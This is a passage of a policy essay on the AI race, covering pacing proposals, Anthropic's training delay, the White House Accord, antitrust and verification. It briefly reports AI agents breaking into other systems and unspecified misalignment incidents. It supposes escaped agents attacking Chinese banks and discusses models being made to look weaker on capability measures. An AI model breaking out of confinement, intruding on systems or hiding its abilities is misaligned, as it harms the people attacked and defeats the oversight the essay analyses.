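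Aschenbrenner argues that this dominance could also be permanent. A ruler with a loyal robot army and reliable lie detectors would have no reason to fear a coup or a revolt, so a dictatorship could last indefinitely for the first time. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it lets people discover and correct mistakes, which is the best reason to prefer a democratic winner.

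The newsletter Nonzero objected in February 2026 that Americans judge China by how it governs at home and overlook how the United States and China behave abroad. It listed American attacks that it considers violations of the United Nations Charter, including the invasions of Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003, the bombing of Serbia in 1999, the air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the invasion of Venezuela in January 2026. By its account, China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

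The comparison is useful but incomplete, because for most of that period the United States was much stronger and had more opportunity to use force. China's restraint may partly reflect its weakness, and it also threatens to take Taiwan. We can't learn from either record how a government would behave if nobody could resist it, though America's suggests that an elected government with few rivals will still attack other countries.

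A democracy that won the race might not stay democratic either. Aschenbrenner fears that AI would give China's government obedient soldiers and tireless informers, but they would be just as obedient to the American government. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. In 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for the mass surveillance of Americans, so the risk is not remote. Elections and courts are the reason to prefer a democratic winner, but they would have to withstand a government that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation.

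On balance, dominance by an authoritarian state looks worse than dominance by a democracy, because its people would have even less chance of correcting its mistakes. But advocates of racing often compare only American dominance with Chinese dominance, and leave out a third outcome in which neither country can dominate. Most countries would prefer that to being ruled by either, and it is also the most likely outcome if leads stay short.

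### Whether racing makes victory more likely

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to assume that it will face an all-out Chinese effort. If China would race no matter what America did, the United States would gain little by holding back. But the public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American race meant to beat an all-out Chinese effort could cause China to start one.

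They illustrate the choice with a payoff table and change it in two steps. Each number is the payoff to one country, and the two countries are in the same position.

| | Advocates' view | After adding the risks of racing | After doubting that first place is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

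They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So if a country has any doubt that its rival will hold back, and cannot influence that choice, it should still race.

Their conclusion therefore depends on how much one country's choice influences its rival's. If the rival has only a 10 percent chance of holding back when the country races, racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 on average. Restraint is worth 3 times the chance that the rival holds back in return, so it is the better choice if that chance is above 40 percent. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

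Hurrying can also fail to widen a lead. Arbel and Tokson argue that if America makes discoveries sooner, China will copy them sooner. Chip controls avoid this problem because they slow only the rival, which is a reason to treat them separately from deregulation. But if they worked well enough to make American dominance look likely, they would also give China more reason to fear that it was running out of time.

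### Multiplying the premises

A person can find every premise plausible and still have good reason to reject the conclusion, because the conclusion depends on all of them being true. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three imaginary people. Each of the first three percentages is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| | Doubter | Undecided | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
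| Some attainable AI would be decisive | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| The first to build it holds it alone for long enough | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| The builder keeps control of it | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that being first brings lasting dominance | 3% | 21% | 73% |
| Rise in the country's chance of being first if it races | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| Chance that racing changes which country dominates | 0.3% | 4.2% | 22% |
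| How much worse the rival's dominance would be than its own, as a share of the harm of a disaster | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Largest added risk of disaster worth accepting | 0.06 points | 2.1 points | 22 points |

The undecided person multiplies 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 to get a 21 percent chance that the winner will dominate. Racing raises their own country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and lowers the rival's by the same amount, so it changes who dominates in 4.2 percent of cases. The person thinks changing who dominates matters half as much as avoiding a disaster, so racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of disaster by less than 2.1 percentage points.

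That is a small allowance. In Gan's model, if a single lab goes at full speed instead of making the milder cut to its research, the chance of catastrophe rises by 7 percentage points, which is too much for the undecided person but acceptable to the believer. Gan modelled companies rather than countries, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

The believer's estimates may be inconsistent. If the 90 percent chance of holding the advantage alone depends on explosive self-improvement, a 90 percent chance of controlling the result is hard to defend. Lowering the chance of control to 30 percent cuts the acceptable added risk from 22 points to about 7. If racing makes the rival race too, the country's chance of winning rises by less than 30 points, and the danger grows.

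It also matters how bad a rival's dominance would be compared with a disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Someone who agrees with the slogan would rate a rival's dominance as more than 100 percent as bad as a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean towards the opposite view, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. People have outlived every tyranny so far, so the slogan is most persuasive to those who share Aschenbrenner's fear that the next one could be permanent.

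### A lead worth having

The table leaves out how a lead can benefit a country that never dominates anyone. Anthropic gives the example of the Firefox browser, whose makers fixed more security flaws in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American systems before anyone repaired them. Bauschard, who is sceptical of race talk, agrees that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves, but asks what a given lead would let one side do to the other.

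For defence, the first few months of a lead matter most. Suppose a country needs four months to repair the worst flaws that a new model can find. A four-month lead lets it finish before its rival has a similar model, and another year of lead would add much less protection. A government can weigh this protection against other goods, including time to test a model properly, as it does when deciding how much to spend on submarines.

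A government that wants dominance has the opposite incentive. A lead of a few months gives it no control over a nuclear-armed rival, so it has to keep extending the lead, and nobody can tell it in advance how much will be enough. Any precaution that delays it by a month might then seem likely to lose everything. This is how a lead worth having comes to seem worth any sacrifice, although the evidence that such a sacrifice would bring lasting control is weak.

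## Whether a leader can slow down

A country or company that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. If its closest rival is eight months behind, the leader can stop for a few months to study the model it has and still be first to build the next one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that even if AI systems do most of the safety research, they too need time to do it.

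*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats a lead as a deadline, set by the longest delay that would not let a rival overtake. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan adds that year to the 18 months that development would take at full speed, which gives a lab a total of 30 months.

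Whether 30 months is enough depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, a regulator caps the chance of catastrophe at about 1 percent a month. Without protection, the final model's risk would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If the lab put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. If the research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the cap and the 30-month deadline. If the lab's lead allowed only four months of delay, the research would have to be at least 78 percent as productive. The real minimums would be higher in both cases, because the lab also needs compute to build the models.

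A lab loses less by waiting than it might seem, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. If compute doubles every six months, a lab that starts a year late has four times as much. It can then follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half, and use the rest for safety work and customers. At the productivity Gan assumes, the plan of this kind that loses the least customer value begins with 7.5 months of safety research and reduces the value customers receive over five years by about 4 percent.

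A company can use a three-month lead to slow down only once. After that, it is level with its rival, and the pressure to skip tests is strongest. To regain the lead, it must go faster than its rival, which leaves it less time to study each model.

In the second part of his essay, Amodei admits the related problem that being ahead "accelerates the field". But he wants other companies to copy Anthropic's precautions, and thinks they are more likely to copy the company in front. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices, though this is Anthropic's own account of its influence.

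How long a leader can slow down without losing its lead depends on who else slows down. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company acting alone can therefore give up a few months at most. If a common rule slows all American companies, none of them loses ground to another, and the limit becomes the country's lead over China. An agreement with China would remove that limit too, as long as nobody else was close behind.

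Experts disagree about how much time safety work would take. In September, Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States might manage with its own lead if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is, only an international agreement would do, because no country's lead is long enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

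### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, limited to what they could verify. Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

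On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around the model's weights. No incident prompted the decision. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so it made this delay without being committed to one.

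Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research. The model that starts training in January can use whatever the researchers learned in the meantime.

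Both judgments can be right. Customers may get the new model six weeks late, which could cost Anthropic sales, while the research that leads to dangerous systems hardly slows down. The delay gives the rest of the world very little time. It lets Anthropic improve its security before it has something more valuable to steal, and it uses up little of the company's research lead, so a rival could do the same without losing much ground. But it removes none of the conditions of a race to the bottom, because rivals are still free to carry on and being first is worth as much to them as before.

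At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

The waiting period could matter more than the six-week delay, although it sounds like the smallest of these measures. When AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a company that can't yet use its newest model has to continue its research with a weaker one, and this wait recurs with each new model. Lifland estimates that if a company kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do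 nearly all office work about four weeks later.

Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days of every frontier company. Lifland expects that to delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

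A legally required waiting period would remove two conditions of a race to the bottom among American companies. It would bind all of them, and it would make first place less valuable because the winner could not immediately use its new model to pull further ahead. The law would not bind a Chinese developer or make first place less valuable to it.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposes for legislation. The other four are compulsory risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block a model that has become too dangerous for its safeguards. Lifland supports the first three of these. He also agrees that governments should be able to block a model, but would rather control the industry's pace by capping the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check compute by counting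 chips, whereas METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment even in Anthropic's existing models.

### A limit on ability

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal the day Amodei announced the delay. They want AI developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could pass each limit only by showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change as the science improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

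In an ordinary race, a company that spends an extra month on safeguards falls a month behind. Under the proposal, a company that reached a limit could move ahead only by improving its safeguards, so this work would no longer set it back against its rivals. The proposal would bind every company that accepted it, but they would all need to trust the way ability is measured.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

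perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a passage has only two words to predict, and the model gives the first a probability of one half and the second a probability of one eighth. The perplexity is then 4, so the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate, and it has improved steadily as models have become more capable.

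Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Two models can predict text equally well even though one has also practised thousands of programming tasks and can do a week's work alone. He also thought developers could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to predict the test passages badly without making it worse at anything else.

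Kaplan's third objection was that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as Revesz expected a pollution rule to shift competition elsewhere. That shift could be harmful, because OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed reinforcement learning after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

Although Kaplan rejected a rival's idea, he published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to work on a better one. His article also contains a warning for anyone who would rather limit compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for a frontier model under California's AI law. If better methods make compute six times as productive each year, a regulator who wanted to hold models' abilities constant would have to divide the compute limit by six every year.

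Any limit will be imperfect. A cap on compute is easier to check than a cap on measured ability, but it becomes less effective as methods improve. A cap on measured ability accounts for these improvements but gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. Using several measures together would make cheating harder. As of early December, OpenAI's proposal had neither an agreed measure nor anyone to enforce it.

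### What the Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence already covers six companies. Each must set up four layers of control, according to the accord's text as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not break into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
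2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The text gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. By the end of the month, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing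 their work.

The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, since anyone can ask in January whether it has hired an auditor. But the Accord does not require companies to publish the results, so the dates don't help outsiders learn what the auditor found. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose a cheat, but they can't see inside one another's laboratories, and they have less reason to speak up about a weakness they share.

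Gan does not expect the Accord to slow the race, even with honest audits, because audits don't change each lab's reward for arriving early. If audits made safety research more productive, labs would speed up, which would cancel between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety.

Gan's conclusion is about speed, and audits can be useful at any speed. Gan's model leaves out how monitoring works, so it can't show whether an auditor would have noticed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. Audits could also help prepare for a speed limit, because evaluators inside each company could expose the secret racing that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

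One condition of a race to the bottom is that nothing binds all the competitors. The Accord weakens that condition, but only for controls and audits, and only among its six signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That would extend the steps to other companies, but each company could still go as fast as it liked.

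### Antitrust law and the incumbents

Companies that agreed to slow down might break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise to improve products more slowly could be such an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

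Courts normally require evidence of an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of one. An actual pact on development speed would be easier to challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbade its members to compete on price. The society made a race-to-the-bottom argument, that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court ruled that a profession could not suspend competition because it thought competition unsafe. The decision leaves room for safety standards, but it is a bad precedent for companies that want to decide privately how fast their industry should move.

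Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. Official guidance already allows some joint standard-setting, if its benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Gan leaves open whether customers would gain overall from exempting agreements on safety and pace. In the model, a common speed limit frees compute to serve customers with existing models but makes them wait longer for better ones.

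Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law is much less of an obstacle if Congress sets the limit, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and antitrust law generally protects their right to ask for one. Antitrust concerns therefore weigh against leaving pacing to the industry rather than against pacing itself.

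A related charge is that pacing protects the companies already in front. Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Amodei's call let the largest developers present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

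The charge that leading companies support rules to entrench themselves is stronger against some rules than others. An audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so requiring every developer to buy one would favour the largest companies. A waiting period for the most capable new models would instead hold back the leaders first and let others catch up. A cap on each company's total compute might also help small developers, but a freeze on new data centres would preserve the present ranking. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by exempting developers well behind the frontier and having people with no shares in the companies draft the rules.

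### Beijing and Manchester

A rule that applies to all AI developers in the United States can use up the country's lead over China but can't extend it. Amodei welcomed the incident hotline that the two governments agreed on in September. But neither the hotline nor the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November would limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

Lifland would go much further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. The plan suits a coordination game. The danger is that China would use the pause to catch up while it negotiated. How much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how long its leaders waited before deciding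 that the talks had failed. Public pressure for a deal is also growing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. When Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, it will seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is a better place to seek agreement than a group of democracies because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. The Compact could make independent checks normal in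 more countries, but none of its announced topics would limit the speed of AI development.

A slowdown that bound both powers would close the last gap in any national rule, which is that a foreign competitor can ignore it. It would also create a strong temptation to cheat. Gan notes that when everyone obeys a common rule, their chances of winning stay the same, so a competitor can still improve its chances by secretly speeding up. Each side would therefore want to check on the other, and some rules are far easier to check than others. The middle column of the table is based on Gan.

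| Rule | What an inspector must observe | Could a foreign inspector see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in AI research, with compute left for customers | That no compute trains or improves a model | Only with monitoring inside the data centres |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How the company classifies each use, and the safety research it publishes | Partly, since anyone can read published research |
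| Waiting period before using a new model for research | Which model the researchers use | Hardly, without people inside the company |
| Cap on monthly risk | The danger itself, as outside experts judge it | No, unless both sides trust the same experts |

Satellites can find a large data centre and its power station, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government could let foreign inspectors in to check, but the inspectors might learn its companies' methods or its army's secrets. Better AI methods make checking harder, because they let a small, unnoticed site do more.

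The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty when they tried to ban nuclear tests. They could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. In 1963 they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and went on testing underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from a distance, so the treaty required almost no trust. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race.

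Narrow agreements on AI could work the same way, by covering only what each side can check or would want to do anyway. Suppose a group of American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into Chinese banks. Beijing might take this for an attack. American officials could use the hotline to explain what had happened, and support their account with technical details that helped the banks shut the agents out. Both governments would want that call, even if they disliked each other. Similarly, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither wanted a machine to start a war by mistake. Governments could also exchange methods for keeping agents confined, as long as these did not make the models more capable.

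Critics can fairly reply that such agreements do not slow the race and might make leaders feel safer than they are. A hotline does not remove the conditions that cause a race to the bottom, but it makes one kind of accident less likely to become a war and gives officials on both sides someone to call if they later want to negotiate about the speed of AI development.

### Paying for safety research

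A single government can act without waiting for its companies to agree or for Beijing to respond. The law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel (a co-author of *The AI Race Isn't Real*) propose tax credits for AI safety research. The credits are meant to reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it takes care.

Suppose a safety project costs a company $100 million and brings it $80 million in better products and reputation, while preventing accidents would benefit other people far more. The company will not pay for it. A 30 percent tax credit would cut the company's cost to $70 million, so the project would go ahead. The existing American research credit rewards a company equally for making a model safer and for making it more powerful, and a separate safety credit would shift the incentive toward safety. The safety credit raises no antitrust problem, and small developers could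 claim it too. Many of them have no profits and owe little income tax, so the government would have to pay them the credit in cash.

Deciding which safety work qualifies for the tax credit is difficult. Companies would gladly claim it for work they would do anyway to improve their products. The credit should favour what Dafoe calls residual safety, such as tests for dangerous abilities that no customer asks about. Tax officials are not well placed to recognise such work, and might need help from a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

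A credit also pays for researchers and chips but not for lost time. A company that delays a finished model by two months may lose far more in sales than it spends on testing. And companies might use safer methods to go faster, as the labs do in Gan's model.

Congress could make the credit conditional on publishing the results. Each discovery would then give a company less of an advantage, so the credit might have to be larger, but competitors could use the discovery too. Those competitors include Chinese companies, which is a drawback if the discovery also makes models more capable. If it only stops agents from escaping, Americans are safer when Chinese developers use it.
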